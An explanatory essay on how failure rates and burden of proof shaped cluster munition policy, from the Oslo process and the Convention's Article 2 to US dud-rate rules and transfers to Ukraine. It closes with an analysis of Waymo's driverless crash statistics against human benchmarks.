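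A dispute over Basra shows how hard this is. Human Rights Watch accused British forces of firing cluster munitions at military targets in residential neighbourhoods around the city. The government replied in 2005 that its forces had not deliberately targeted residential neighbourhoods, which did not answer the accusation. When a BBC interviewer pressed Ingram on the use of cluster bombs in built-up areas, he said that there had been troops and equipment there. An outsider could not judge whether that was a good enough reason without knowing what troops were there and what the commander knew about the people living nearby.

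Lawyers also disagreed about which harm to count. Christopher Greenwood, a British barrister, argued in 2002 that a commander should consider civilians whom duds might injure in the hours after an attack, but not those injured after the war. He thought the later risk depended on too many unknowns, such as when people would return and how quickly someone would clear the land. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the law of war, replied that after decades of experience the long-term danger was easy to foresee, because people come home and have to fetch water and grow food.

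The ICRC has the stronger argument. As Rappert points out, a commander in Greenwood's example knows that the attack will leave duds. The commander doesn't know how far other people's precautions will reduce the danger, but that is a poor reason to count that danger as zero. Greenwood's view also rewards governments for not studying the effects of their bomblets, because they can then more easily say that they could not have foreseen them.

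### Two ways to write a ban

Governments had discussed cluster munitions for years under the Convention on Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. In *Breaking New Ground*, Docherty (2009) counts nearly thirty states that asked for negotiations on the weapon at a conference in November 2006, after the war in Lebanon. Other states refused, and the consensus rule allowed them to block the negotiations. Norway then announced that it would start separate talks, which became known as the Oslo process.

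*Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie, 2009) is the fullest account of those talks. Borrie, a UN disarmament researcher, attended many of the meetings, and Norway paid for his history. Docherty lobbied for the treaty. Both are well informed but were not neutral observers.

In February 2007, 46 of the 49 states that met in Oslo agreed to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008 that would ban "cluster munitions that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". The phrase could mean either that some cluster munitions cause such harm and states should ban those, or that all of them do. In its letter of invitation, Norway had referred to "those" cluster munitions that cause unacceptable harm. The declaration left out the word "those", and Britain was among the states that noticed. Borrie reports that the organisers deliberately left the meaning open because settling it then would have lost them signatures.

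Each reading called for a different kind of treaty. Under the first, negotiators would describe the bad weapons, perhaps as those with a failure rate above 1 percent, and leave the rest legal. Under the second, they would define the whole class, ban it, and then consider exclusions one by one. The difference matters most when the evidence is poor. If nobody can establish how often a certain bomblet fails in war, it stays legal under a treaty that bans only bomblets that fail too often, but a treaty that bans the whole class makes it illegal until its owner makes a case for it.

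Even the campaigners disagreed about how much to ban. Within the Cluster Munition Coalition, an alliance of campaigning groups, Human Rights Watch and Mines Action Canada at first preferred a ban on "inaccurate and unreliable" types, which they thought would attract more governments. Others, including Norwegian People's Aid and Landmine Action, wanted to ban all cluster munitions because they feared that sorting good bomblets from bad would lead to the kind of technical debate that had already gone on for years in Geneva.

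### Montreux, April 2007

Two months after Oslo, the ICRC gathered about 90 diplomats, officers, engineers and campaigners in Montreux, Switzerland. China, Israel, Russia and the United States, which stayed out of the Oslo process, also took part. Dullum, then working on the M85 study, presented Norway's test results and early findings from Lebanon. He said that more than 5 percent of the M85s in Lebanon had probably failed, a rate that clearly conflicted with the test results.

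Someone asked why armies could not test under more realistic conditions. Dullum replied that if Norway regularly did so, it would create a big unexploded ordnance problem. To show that the failure rate is below 1 percent in mud, snow and orchards, an army would have to fire hundreds of bomblets into each. His answer weakened the case for a treaty based on failure rates, because such a treaty would in practice rely on tests done in easier conditions than war.

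Borrie writes that defenders of cluster munitions responded to the field evidence by simply denying the problem, "without much in the way of supporting argument". When other participants asked how Switzerland could be so sure of its Israeli-made M85s, a representative of the Swiss arms procurement agency eventually admitted that it was confident because the bomblets were assembled in Switzerland.

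Germany nevertheless circulated a draft at Montreux that would have banned cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1 percent and let armies use "reliable" and "accurate" ones for another ten years. Borrie thinks many states and campaigners would have welcomed it two years earlier, but critics now objected that nobody could verify the failure rate.

### The blanks in the Vienna text

Peru hosted the next round of negotiations in Lima in May. The draft discussed there defined a "prohibited cluster munition", which let governments assume that other cluster munitions would remain legal. About 15 states, mostly American allies, formed a loose group called the Like-minded, which included Britain, France, Germany and Japan. Most members hoped to keep at least some of their cluster munitions.

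The campaigners worried that the organisers would give way. In October 2007 Thomas Nash, who coordinated the coalition, e-mailed the seven governments steering the process and urged them to ban the whole class of weapons first. He wrote that states wanting broad exceptions would then find them harder to get, because they would have to support their claims with "a higher level of evidence". Don MacKay, the New Zealand ambassador who ran the talks on definitions, reached a similar conclusion because he needed a way to organise the discussion, and going through "what's out and what's in" was easier.

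The draft for the next conference, in Vienna in December 2007, followed this method. Under Article 1, states would never use or possess cluster munitions "under any circumstances". Article 2 defined them as munitions designed to release explosive submunitions, then added "It does not mean the following" above a list of (a), (b) and (c), each followed only by three dots. A government that wanted to keep a weapon would have to propose words to fill a blank and persuade the others to accept them.

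Delegates from 138 states registered for Vienna, about twice as many as had gone to Lima. Some exclusions caused little trouble, such as those for smoke, flares and mines, which other treaties already covered. The argument was over explosive bomblets. Britain, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland wanted to exempt accurate and reliable ones, and noted that the ICRC itself had called for an end to "inaccurate and unreliable" cluster munitions. The ICRC's delegates answered that the phrase described what was wrong with nearly all cluster munitions and was not meant as a test that some might pass. The M85 study's results from Lebanon were presented at the same conference, and Borrie believes that this "effectively won the burden of proof battle".

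The Like-minded tried again in Wellington in February 2008. By then the campaigners had distinguished exclusions from exceptions. An exclusion was for a weapon that releases submunitions but does not have the effects of a cluster munition, while an exception was for a weapon that does have those effects but that its owner wants to keep. Britain's proposal to exempt "direct fire" weapons shows the difference. It would have protected a helicopter rocket because it flies flat instead of in an arc, but the flight path doesn't explain why the rocket's bomblets would do less harm.

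MacKay refused to put any of the proposals into the draft and attached them as a separate compendium instead. The unchanged text went to the final negotiations in Dublin, where 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 30 May 2008.

### What Article 2 allows

The final definition covers any conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions that weigh less than 20 kilograms each. Apart from minor exclusions, such as those for smoke and air defence, a weapon with explosive submunitions is exempt from the ban only if it has every feature in the table below, and the M85 has none of them.

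| Feature | Required for exclusion | M85 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of submunitions | Fewer than 10 | 49 in each shell |
| Weight of each | More than 4 kg | About 0.3 kg |
| Targeting | Each finds and attacks a single target | Explodes where it lands |
| Self-destruct mechanism | Electronic | Burning powder |
| Self-deactivation | Electronic, for example a battery that runs down and leaves the fuze dead | None |

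The treaty sets no failure rate, so an inspector can check a weapon by counting the submunitions, weighing one and opening its fuze, without knowing how many would explode in the field. The limit on the number of submunitions also limits the number of duds. A shell with two submunitions can leave at most two duds, whereas an M85 shell left about five at the failure rate found in Lebanon. Docherty regards the requirement to meet every condition as one of the treaty's advances, because it leaves less room for weapons to escape the ban.

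These conditions suited Germany's SMArt 155 shell and the French and Swedish BONUS shell. Both carry submunitions that use sensors to look for armoured vehicles. Several governments, including Norway's, wanted to keep such weapons legal. Nobody had to produce a field failure rate for them, and there was little record to consult. Borrie notes that a similar American weapon had seen combat only in very small numbers. So the negotiators accepted a safe-use argument based on design for these shells, although they had rejected one for the M85. The small number of submunitions makes this defensible, but it is still an argument about how the weapon should behave. Accepting it also favours countries that can afford such technology, a complaint that some states had already made about Germany's proposal.

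Article 2 also does more than shift the burden of proof. During the negotiations, a government could try to fill one of the blanks, but after Dublin the list was closed. If an engineer now built a small bomblet and somehow showed that only one in ten thousand failed in war, members of the treaty would still have to reject it unless they amended the text.

### Evidence or procedure?

The order of events suggests that procedure did much to shift the burden of proof. The organisers sent out the Vienna text three weeks before the conference at which the M85 study appeared. They had seen early results at Montreux, but they changed the burden of proof before anyone presented the full findings, which then made the change hard to reverse.

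The Like-minded complained about this in Wellington. They said that they were losing control of a text they would have to live with, and that the draft rules for Dublin allowed votes. On one reading of those rules, changing the draft in Dublin would take a two-thirds majority if states could not agree. Some felt that countries with no cluster munitions, and little knowledge of them, should not outvote those that would have to give them up. The Like-minded also objected to campaigners who clapped, filmed delegates and picketed the conference. British diplomats tried to create a sense of crisis, a tactic they called "shock and recover", but it mostly annoyed other delegations. Lebanon and about 30 other governments, many of them in countries with bomblets in the ground, asked MacKay not to change the text.

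Part of the complaint is fair. A small group of governments drafted the text and chose a structure that made its preferred outcome more likely. But the older forum was no more neutral. Under its consensus rule, any one user of cluster munitions could block a ban, so critics had to persuade every government with an interest in refusing. Countries such as Laos and Lebanon also knew a great deal about submunitions that failed to explode, even if they might know less than Britain about fuzes.

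The procedure also allowed the Like-minded to respond with evidence. They had the Vienna text from November 2007 and the M85 study from December, and could have answered with a field count of their own, but the accounts of Vienna and Wellington don't mention one. Several of them had presented the M85 as the best bomblet available, so its failure in Lebanon was evidence against most other bomblets too. That was good reason to reject the exceptions they proposed, but weaker support for a permanent ban on designs that nobody had yet built. To justify that ban, supporters also had to argue that no one could prove such a bomblet safe without first using it on somebody's land. Patricia Lewis, who directed the UN's disarmament research institute, had argued at the Oslo conference for acting early. She acknowledged "gnawing gaps in knowledge" but said that governments knew enough to expect worse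 if they did nothing.

The Like-minded also raised objections about military needs. If the treaty banned all their bomblets at once, their armies would have nothing to replace them with for some years, so they asked for a transition period during which they could keep using the old ones. Opponents replied that it made no sense to ban a weapon for the harm it did to civilians and then permit that harm for another decade, and that a government that wasn't ready could join later. France, which spoke for the group, withdrew its Ogre bomblet when it signed, although the Ogre had a self-destruct mechanism like the M85's.

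The United States rejected the ban altogether. Its officials said that cluster munitions were legitimate weapons and that better engineering and proper use of existing law would deal with the problem. They also said that in many cases a cluster munition did much less unintended damage than single-warhead weapons would on the same mission. Richard Kidd of the State Department told a meeting in Geneva in June 2007 that the threat to civilians was "episodic, manageable" and less harmful worldwide than the threat from other unexploded munitions.

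Kidd had a point about scale, since Borrie accepts that landmines have hurt many more people than cluster munitions. Handicap International, a charity that works with survivors, had confirmed 13,306 casualties from cluster munitions, almost 98 percent of them civilians, and estimated a total of between 55,000 and 100,000. But Kidd spoke only of what happens after a war, leaving out civilians hit during the attack, and ignored what might happen if many more armies acquired the weapon. Riordan records the reply that existing law had not protected the hundreds of civilians whom cluster munitions had killed or maimed in recent wars. The comparison with single-warhead weapons repeated Ingram's argument and needed the same missing data.

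Russia said it saw no need for new restrictions and that governments could not even agree on what a cluster munition was. At an earlier meeting in 2005, a Russian delegate had asked whether the threat was "real or mythical" and decided that it was mythical, at least for modern Russian types. Rappert found the arguments for this highly abstract. China also opposed technical fixes, so even the states that wanted to keep cluster munitions were unlikely to agree on making bomblets more reliable.

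A treaty without these countries cannot bind some of the largest owners of the weapon. Supporters answer that it removes the stockpiles of countries that join and makes the weapon harder for anyone to defend. Riordan mentions that about 130 countries condemned Syria's use of cluster munitions, though Syria had still used them extensively.

The states outside the treaty went on negotiating weaker rules in Geneva for another three years. Those talks collapsed in late 2011, as Borrie (2012) recounts in *Understanding international efforts to address the humanitarian impacts of cluster munitions, 2003-08*. More than 50 governments, most of them members of the new treaty, refused to accept a draft that they thought would undermine the treaty. Because the talks required consensus, a rule that had earlier protected the weapon's users, this refusal blocked an agreement that some of those users wanted.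 The users remained under the older law, which applies to cluster munitions one attack at a time.

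## The American 1 percent rule and the shells sent to Ukraine

The United States accepted that duds were a problem but rejected the ban, preferring to let armies keep any cluster munition that met a measured standard. In January 2001 defence secretary William Cohen wrote that operations in Kosovo and elsewhere had revealed a "significant" concern about unexploded ordnance. He ordered that any submunition approved for production from fiscal year 2005 must work at least 99 percent of the time, but let forces keep using the ones they already had.

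On 19 June 2008, three weeks after the Dublin conference adopted the Convention, Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, set a deadline for the old stock. After 2018, American forces would use only cluster munitions whose submunitions, "after arming, do not result in more than 1% unexploded ordnance". The limit applied "across the range of intended operational environments", and Gates ruled out waivers. Groves and Bromund defend this approach in *The United States Should Not Join the Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2011), written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They argue that an immediate ban would leave the army less able to attack tank columns and massed infantry, while a standard lets it replace unreliable weapons as better ones arrive.

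In 2009 Congress applied the same limit to exports, and it has renewed the restriction in every annual defence budget since. Buyers also had to agree to fire the weapons only at clearly defined military targets, away from civilians. According to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States Cluster Munition Ban Policy*, the Pentagon's export agency stated in 2011 that only one American cluster munition, the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, complied. This bomb carries ten submunitions, and in a 2004 inventory it accounted for about 31,000 of the 627 million submunitions in active stock, or one in 20,000. If the Pentagon had enforced Gates's deadline, the rule would have banned nearly all the cluster munitions it then owned.

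The limit could not ensure that buyers used the weapons carefully. A Saudi-led coalition used the Sensor Fuzed Weapon in Yemen in 2015 and 2016, and the Obama administration suspended cluster munition transfers to Saudi Arabia after reports of their use in civilian areas.

### The 2011 draft protocol and the 2017 reversal

Washington also wanted an international agreement that would restrict cluster munitions without banning them all. The draft protocol that failed in Geneva in 2011 would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. According to Human Rights Watch, armies could have used newer ones indefinitely if they had a self-destruct mechanism, and for 12 years or more if they didn't. The M85s that failed in Lebanon dated from 1990 and had the mechanism, so they would apparently have stayed legal.

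Groves and Bromund had argued that new rules of war are only an expression of opinion unless every party accepts them. A weak rule that bound the largest owners might have prevented more duds than a strict one they ignored, but that depended on how many usable weapons the 1980 cut-off would remove. Human Rights Watch suspected that owners were going to scrap most of the weapons it covered anyway, and complained that the major users refused to provide the numbers.

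Gates's deadline never took effect. On 30 November 2017, thirteen months before it was due, deputy defence secretary Patrick Shanahan replaced the policy. Human Rights Watch's *US Embraces Cluster Munitions* (2017) describes the change as an indefinite delay. Senior commanders could now approve munitions above the limit to meet urgent needs, and the old stock would stay until replacements arrived. Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2022) concludes that this "essentially reversed" the 2008 policy. New purchases now had to meet the 1 percent failure limit, have certain design features, including their own power source and an electronic self-destruct mechanism, or be legal under the Convention.

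Ryan Boone, an analyst quoted in the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' *Pentagon Eases Restrictions on Cluster Munitions*, called the change a stop-gap that avoided a "self-imposed capability gap" while Russia and others fielded new weapons. The replacements were not ready. The Army began its two main programmes for new artillery shells only in 2018, ten years after Gates set the deadline, and with that deadline gone it had less reason to hurry.

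### What it would take to show 1 percent

The export limit remained law, and several allies wanted American technology to improve their own cluster munitions, so there had to be a way to test for compliance. *Testing to Ensure Compliance with 1% Unexploded Ordnance (UXO) Limitations* (Sparrow, Tretiak and colleagues, 2014), a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, adapts older methods of weapons testing to the task. Pentagon guidance called for a test tailored to the weapon that would establish compliance with "reasonable confidence". The amount of testing this requires depends on how one interprets the rule.

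Read literally, the words "after arming" exclude every bomblet that failed to arm, as the "hazardous dud rate" does. Based on Norway's 2006 test, the M85 would narrowly fail a 1 percent limit if all duds counted and easily pass if only armed duds did. In Lebanon it would have failed either way.

The phrase about operational environments makes the rule much stricter. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2019) lists conditions that affect the failure rate, including the delivery technique, the bomblet's age, the air temperature, soft or muddy ground, and trees. Suppose a tester picks ten combinations of these conditions and wants 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent in each. For one combination, 299 bomblets without a failure would be enough. But a type of bomblet with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent, half the legal limit, would pass this test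 only about 22 percent of the time. To give it a 90 percent chance of passing, the tester would need to drop about 2,550 bomblets and allow up to 17 failures. Testing all ten combinations this way would take 25,500 bomblets, and the same type would still have only a 35 percent chance of passing every test.

The limit is much cheaper to meet if it is read as an average. A bomblet that fails 0.5 percent of the time on hard ground and 5.5 percent in mud averages exactly 1 percent if a tenth of the test drops are in mud. An army that fights over ploughed fields in a wet spring will get a failure rate much closer to 5.5 percent. The word "intended" loosens the limit further, since a government could say it intends to use the weapon only on dry, open ground.

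### The decision of July 2023

On 7 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that it would send Ukraine cluster shells for its 155-millimetre howitzers. Secretary of State Antony Blinken's press statement, *Additional U.S. Security Assistance for Ukraine* (2023), called them "highly effective and reliable". According to the Monitor's policy profile, the shells were likely the M864, which holds 72 bomblets, and the older M483A1, which holds 88. The bomblets in both are M42 and M46 grenades.

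Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief, told reporters that the shells had a failure rate below 2.35 percent, according to Inside Defense, a trade news service. He said the figure came from tests between 1998 and 2020, that the studies were classified and that the Pentagon had "high confidence" in them. A defence official quoted in a Washington Post report, which the Sun Journal reprinted, would not say how, when or where the tests took place, or whether they involved real firing or computer simulations.

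The Pentagon's own figure for the shells' failure rate, 2.35 percent, exceeded the export limit of 1 percent. Kahl called the shells "pretty close to 1%", but 100,000 M864 shells would leave about 169,000 duds at 2.35 percent, compared with 72,000 at 1 percent. The export law has no waiver, so President Joe Biden used the Foreign Assistance Act, which lets a president send aid despite such restrictions after determining that the aid is vital to American security interests. Six days later the House of Representatives rejected a ban on the transfers by 276 votes to 147.

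The export law required the government to prove that the shells met the limit, and the government said it could not. The president's determination made the decision depend on whether sending the shells served the national interest instead of whether they met the limit.

### Five failure rates for similar weapons

Critics answered the 2.35 percent figure with several much higher ones, which did not all measure the same thing.

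| Failure rate | What it describes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.35% | The shells selected for Ukraine | Classified tests, 1998 to 2020 |
| 6% | The M864 shell | The Pentagon's last public estimate, over 20 years old in 2023 |
| 6–14% | M42 and M46 grenades | Historic data |
| 10–30% | American cluster weapons in general | Reports from mine clearance specialists |
| At least 20% | M42 and M46 grenades | A clearance charity's estimate from its field work |

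In *US Cluster Munition Transfers Raise Humanitarian Concerns*, Human Rights Watch treats 14 percent, the top of the historic range, as a minimum and expects a higher rate in Ukraine because of wind, vegetation and soil. Kahl answered that the high rates in the press came from tests of older munitions in the 1980s. He could be right. Non-proliferation experts told the Post that the lower figure probably referred to ageing shells with updated fuzes that self-destruct more reliably, although they could not be sure without the data.

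*NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine*, a statement by Norwegian People's Aid, calls the 2.35 percent figure wrong and puts the dud rate at 20 percent or more. The charity still clears M42s and M46s in Iraq and Lebanon, and describes them as old grenades with no self-destruct mechanism. The statement does not say how many bomblets had fallen where the charity found the duds, so its estimate is weaker evidence than the M85 count in Lebanon, where researchers worked out the number of shells. Both figures may also be roughly correct, the lower for tests of improved shells and the higher for old shells used in war.

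The M85's history suggests how much higher failure rates might be in war than in tests. British M85s failed 2.3 percent of the time at Hjerkinn, almost the same as the Pentagon's figure, and Israeli ones failed about 10 percent of the time in Lebanon. If the shells sent to Ukraine did as much worse in war, they would also fail about 10 percent of the time. This is only a guess, because the fuzes and the ground differ, but the Pentagon published nothing that would rule it out. The Diplomat's *Harvest of Duds* (2023) adds that the Army's test site in the Sonoran Desert has hard-packed soil and few trees, and that one shipment of M864s seen in Ukraine had markings dating it to 1995.

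The Pentagon may have had good reason to hide details of a weapon's performance from an enemy who was about to face it. But to judge the figure, an outsider would need to know at least the type of fuze, the ground, the number of shells and whether unarmed duds counted. An outsider would also need to know how the Pentagon chose the shells. Its spokesman said officials were "carefully selecting" munitions with dud rates of 2.35 percent or less. If they tested many batches and picked the best, some of those batches will have done well by luck and will do worse in use.

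Inspectors with security clearance could have checked all this without publishing it. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, was open to the transfer. When asked whether munitions with such a low rate existed, he said officials had repeatedly told him they did. Even a senior overseer was therefore relying on the Pentagon's word.

### The case for sending them

Ukraine was short of shells. Its defence minister, Oleksii Reznikov, told the Post that Russia was firing three or four times as many as Ukraine, and Western factories could not keep up. Kahl argued that "the worst thing for civilians in Ukraine is for Russia to win the war". A failure rate cannot show whether he was right. A great many duds might be acceptable if the shells helped to hold back an occupying army, but even 1 percent might be too many if they made little difference. The rate does affect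 the shells' military value. A former American artillery officer told the newspaper that duds slow an army's advance across ground it has shelled, and unexploded munitions killed several American soldiers during and after the 1991 Gulf War.

Kahl also said that Russian cluster munitions failed 30 to 40 percent of the time. If that figure came from the battlefield, he was comparing battlefield failures with an American test result. Even a fair comparison would show only that American bomblets failed less often than Russian ones. The American duds would still add to those Ukraine already had to clear.

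Ukraine promised in writing not to fire the shells in "civilian-populated urban environments" and to record where it used them. This was narrower than the promise required of earlier buyers, who had to keep the weapons out of any area where civilians normally lived, which would include villages and farms. Reznikov said that the shells were only for fields. The agreement is classified, but American officials later said that Ukraine had kept to its limits, according to Euromaidan Press' *Türkiye wants to send Ukraine old US-made cluster munitions*. Before making these promises, Ukraine had denied using cluster munitions around Izium in 2022, although the United Nations and Human Rights Watch found that it had. Unlike a dud rate, firing records could show whether Ukraine kept its word.

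The argument from alternatives can be partly measured. Groves and Bromund, like the British ministers before them, say that single-warhead munitions would do more harm. At a failure rate of 2.35 percent, an M864 shell leaves about 1.7 duds on average. If about 5 percent of ordinary high-explosive shells fail, as Norwegian firing reports suggest, 34 of them would leave as many. At 14 percent, the M864 leaves ten duds, as many as 200 ordinary shells. So cluster shells leave fewer duds only if each replaces dozens or hundreds of ordinary ones. These figures don't measure how dangerous each dud is, or how many people the explosions themselves kill.

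### No field rate from Ukraine yet

Between July 2023 and October 2024 the United States announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine, without disclosing the quantities. The evidence published since then does not include an adequate field count of how often they failed. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Major Findings Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025) records more than 1,200 casualties from cluster munitions in Ukraine since February 2022, but that figure includes victims of both sides' weapons and does not measure the number of duds. The report also lists about 40 attacks in 2024 for which nobody reported the number of casualties. Loren Persi, who leads the Monitor's research team, told UN News that an accurate total could be years away (*Ukraine records highest toll from cluster munitions for third year running*, 2025).

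If Ukraine has kept its firing records as promised, they could eventually show how many submunitions were fired. Researchers could multiply the shells fired at a site by 72 or 88, the number of submunitions in each shell depending on its type, and compare the result with the duds that clearance teams find there. That would be a better count than the one in Lebanon, where Israel published no firing data. Ukraine would have to release the records, and clearance teams would have to identify each dud by type.

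### Withdrawal, new contracts and old shells

Lithuania gave notice in September 2024 that it would leave the Convention, and its withdrawal took effect in March 2025. In the notice, as quoted by Norwegian People's Aid, the government praised the newer technology and committed itself to adopting such munitions. The Convention's list of exemptions is closed, so a government that thinks a better bomblet should be exempt has to get the text amended or leave. Under a rule like the American one, Lithuania could have stayed, but it would have had to support its claim about the newer munitions with test results.

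The United States has moved further from the Convention. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026) reports that it had abstained every year on a UN resolution supporting the Convention, but joined Russia in voting against the resolution in December 2025. Three months earlier, Israel had signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States. According to Mines Action Canada (2026), the Monitor also found evidence that the United States itself intends to resume producing them.

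Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, up from 314 in 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026). A small part of the rise may come from a difference in who was counted, since the 2024 figure excluded soldiers and about 13 percent of the 2025 casualties with a known status were not civilians. Attacks caused 946 of the 2025 casualties, which a lower failure rate would not have prevented, and leftover munitions caused 117. Nobody has confirmed any use by a member of the Convention since governments adopted it.

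In August 2026 the State Department told Congress that it was prepared to let Türkiye send Ukraine American-designed cluster munitions containing more than 10 million submunitions. Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye Seeks to Transfer US Cluster Munitions to Ukraine* (2026) lists 47,000 artillery shells of a type that the US Army retired in 1994, each with 180 M42 grenades. Those shells alone would leave about 200,000 duds at the Pentagon's 2023 failure rate and nearly 1.2 million at 14 percent. In 2023 Kahl had stressed that the Pentagon was holding back its less reliable types. The passages that Human Rights Watch quotes from the 2026 letter give no failure rate, but state that Ukraine already has munitions "of the same or essentially similar type". Congress had 15 days to object, and bne IntelliNews' *Ankara ‘incompetence’ exposes sensitive US arms sale to Ukraine* reports that they passed without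 formal opposition while negotiations over the sale continued.

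## Driverless cars: safety arguments against miles and crashes

A driverless car logs every mile it drives, so its maker knows its exposure precisely and doesn't need estimates like those King and colleagues made for the M85. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes its driverless miles alongside its crashes, and few AI products have exposure data as good. The record favours Waymo, but it also shows that a good average can leave out a lot.

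### How many miles a record needs

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, asked how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it killed no more people per mile than human drivers did. In 2013 American road crashes killed 32,719 people over nearly 3 trillion miles, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. The calculation is the one behind the 299 bomblets that would have to explode in a row, with a 0.0000000109 chance of a death in each mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death falls to 5 percent when

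*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting the cars on sale.

Waymo has now driven that far, but it did so while carrying passengers. Waymo counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. More than a third of those miles came in the last six months, since the total at the end of 2025 was 170.7 million, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), which takes the figure from Waymo's disclosures. In late October, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said Waymo had driven more than 300 million miles autonomously, according to a Chinese news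 report, 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). Nearly all this evidence arrived after regulators had let the cars carry the public, so it could not have helped them decide whether to allow it.

Driving 275 million miles is enough to show a lower death rate than that of human drivers only if nobody has died. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped cars, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo was not to blame, but a fair comparison has to count this death because the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles also includes deaths caused by somebody else's mistake. With one death, the same calculation requires about 435 million miles, and with two about 578 million. Even cars with one fifth of the human death rate would have only a 55 percent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death.

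Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles for more ambitious claims, and for injuries as well as deaths:

| Claim to support with 95 percent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than the human rate, if there are no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The fleet's own rate, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| At least some improvement, if the fleet is 20 percent better than humans (80 percent chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million |

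To estimate the death rate to within 20 percent, a researcher has to observe about (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² = 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Injuries are about 70 times as common, and Waymo's mileage already exceeds every figure in the injury column. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles to judge deaths separately.

The US traffic death rate, which serves as the benchmark, changes over time. It was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 and 1.20 in 2024, and at the 2024 rate the first figure in the table would be 250 million. The rate is also national and includes freeways, so it is a poor guide to how often people die on the city streets where Waymo does most of its driving.

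### Waymo's safety case and its crash rates

Waymo bases its decision to release a new version of its software on a safety case rather than on past crash rates. The safety case has to show an "absence of unreasonable risk" before the cars run without a driver. Waymo's engineers compare each version with set criteria for the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and the way the company operates it. Some of the evidence comes from simulations, including a study in which researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver.

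The crash record is a check on this process after release. Waymo states that having fewer crashes than human drivers does not by itself make a car "safe enough".

For the crash comparison, Waymo uses the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. It counts crashes whoever was at fault. The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes and total mileage in the same counties. It covers passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, and Waymo weights it towards the districts where its own cars drive most. In Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta together, the results up to June 2026 were:

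| Outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts come from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals use a standard calculation for rare events that treats the human benchmark as exactly known. This is reasonable because people drive billions of miles in these cities, so the benchmark has little chance error, but it ignores any mistake in how Waymo built the benchmark.

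Waymo's researchers have published the method in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into 11 types. An earlier comparison of 7.1 million miles found 80 percent fewer injury crashes and 55 percent fewer police-reported ones, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of crash types. The injury figure has barely changed while the mileage has grown 38-fold, so luck in the early miles can't explain it.

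The improvement varies by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 404, a reduction of 96 percent. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes against an expected 169, a reduction of only 48 percent, and these now make up almost half of its injury crashes. In some of them, another driver hit a Waymo from behind, and a better driving system can prevent only some of these. For head-on crashes that set off an airbag, Waymo had nine against an expected 13, a difference too small to mean much.

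### Is the human benchmark fair?

Waymo wrote the studies, chose the outcomes and runs the website, so an outside check matters. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, made one in July 2026. Its researchers started with the crashes that all companies reported to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates and incidents that were not crashes, and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. For example, if someone complained of pain but then left, the researchers assumed nobody would have called the police.

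Only 22 percent of the 736 remaining public-road crashes met that standard. In 64 of those that did, a Waymo was driving itself with nobody at the wheel. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that this is 68 percent fewer crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, about 50 million miles, and that there were 81 percent fewer injury crashes. With 64 crashes, the uncertainty from chance alone puts the 68 percent figure between roughly 59 and 75 percent. The institute did its own analysis, but the mileage and crash reports came from Waymo.

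The two analyses disagree about San Francisco. Waymo reported a 90 percent reduction in injury crashes there, its largest in any city, while IIHS found only 35 percent fewer police-reportable crashes. The only worse result in the IIHS analysis was in Austin, where Waymo did 4 percent worse than humans in a small sample. Waymo's own injury rate differs little between cities, from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, but the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so the percentage reduction depends mostly on the benchmark. IIHS counted less serious crashes and covered earlier years, and Waymo's weighting raises the benchmark if its cars drive more in districts where people crash more. These differences may explain the gap, but readers need to know which crashes and which human drivers a reduction for San Francisco refers to.

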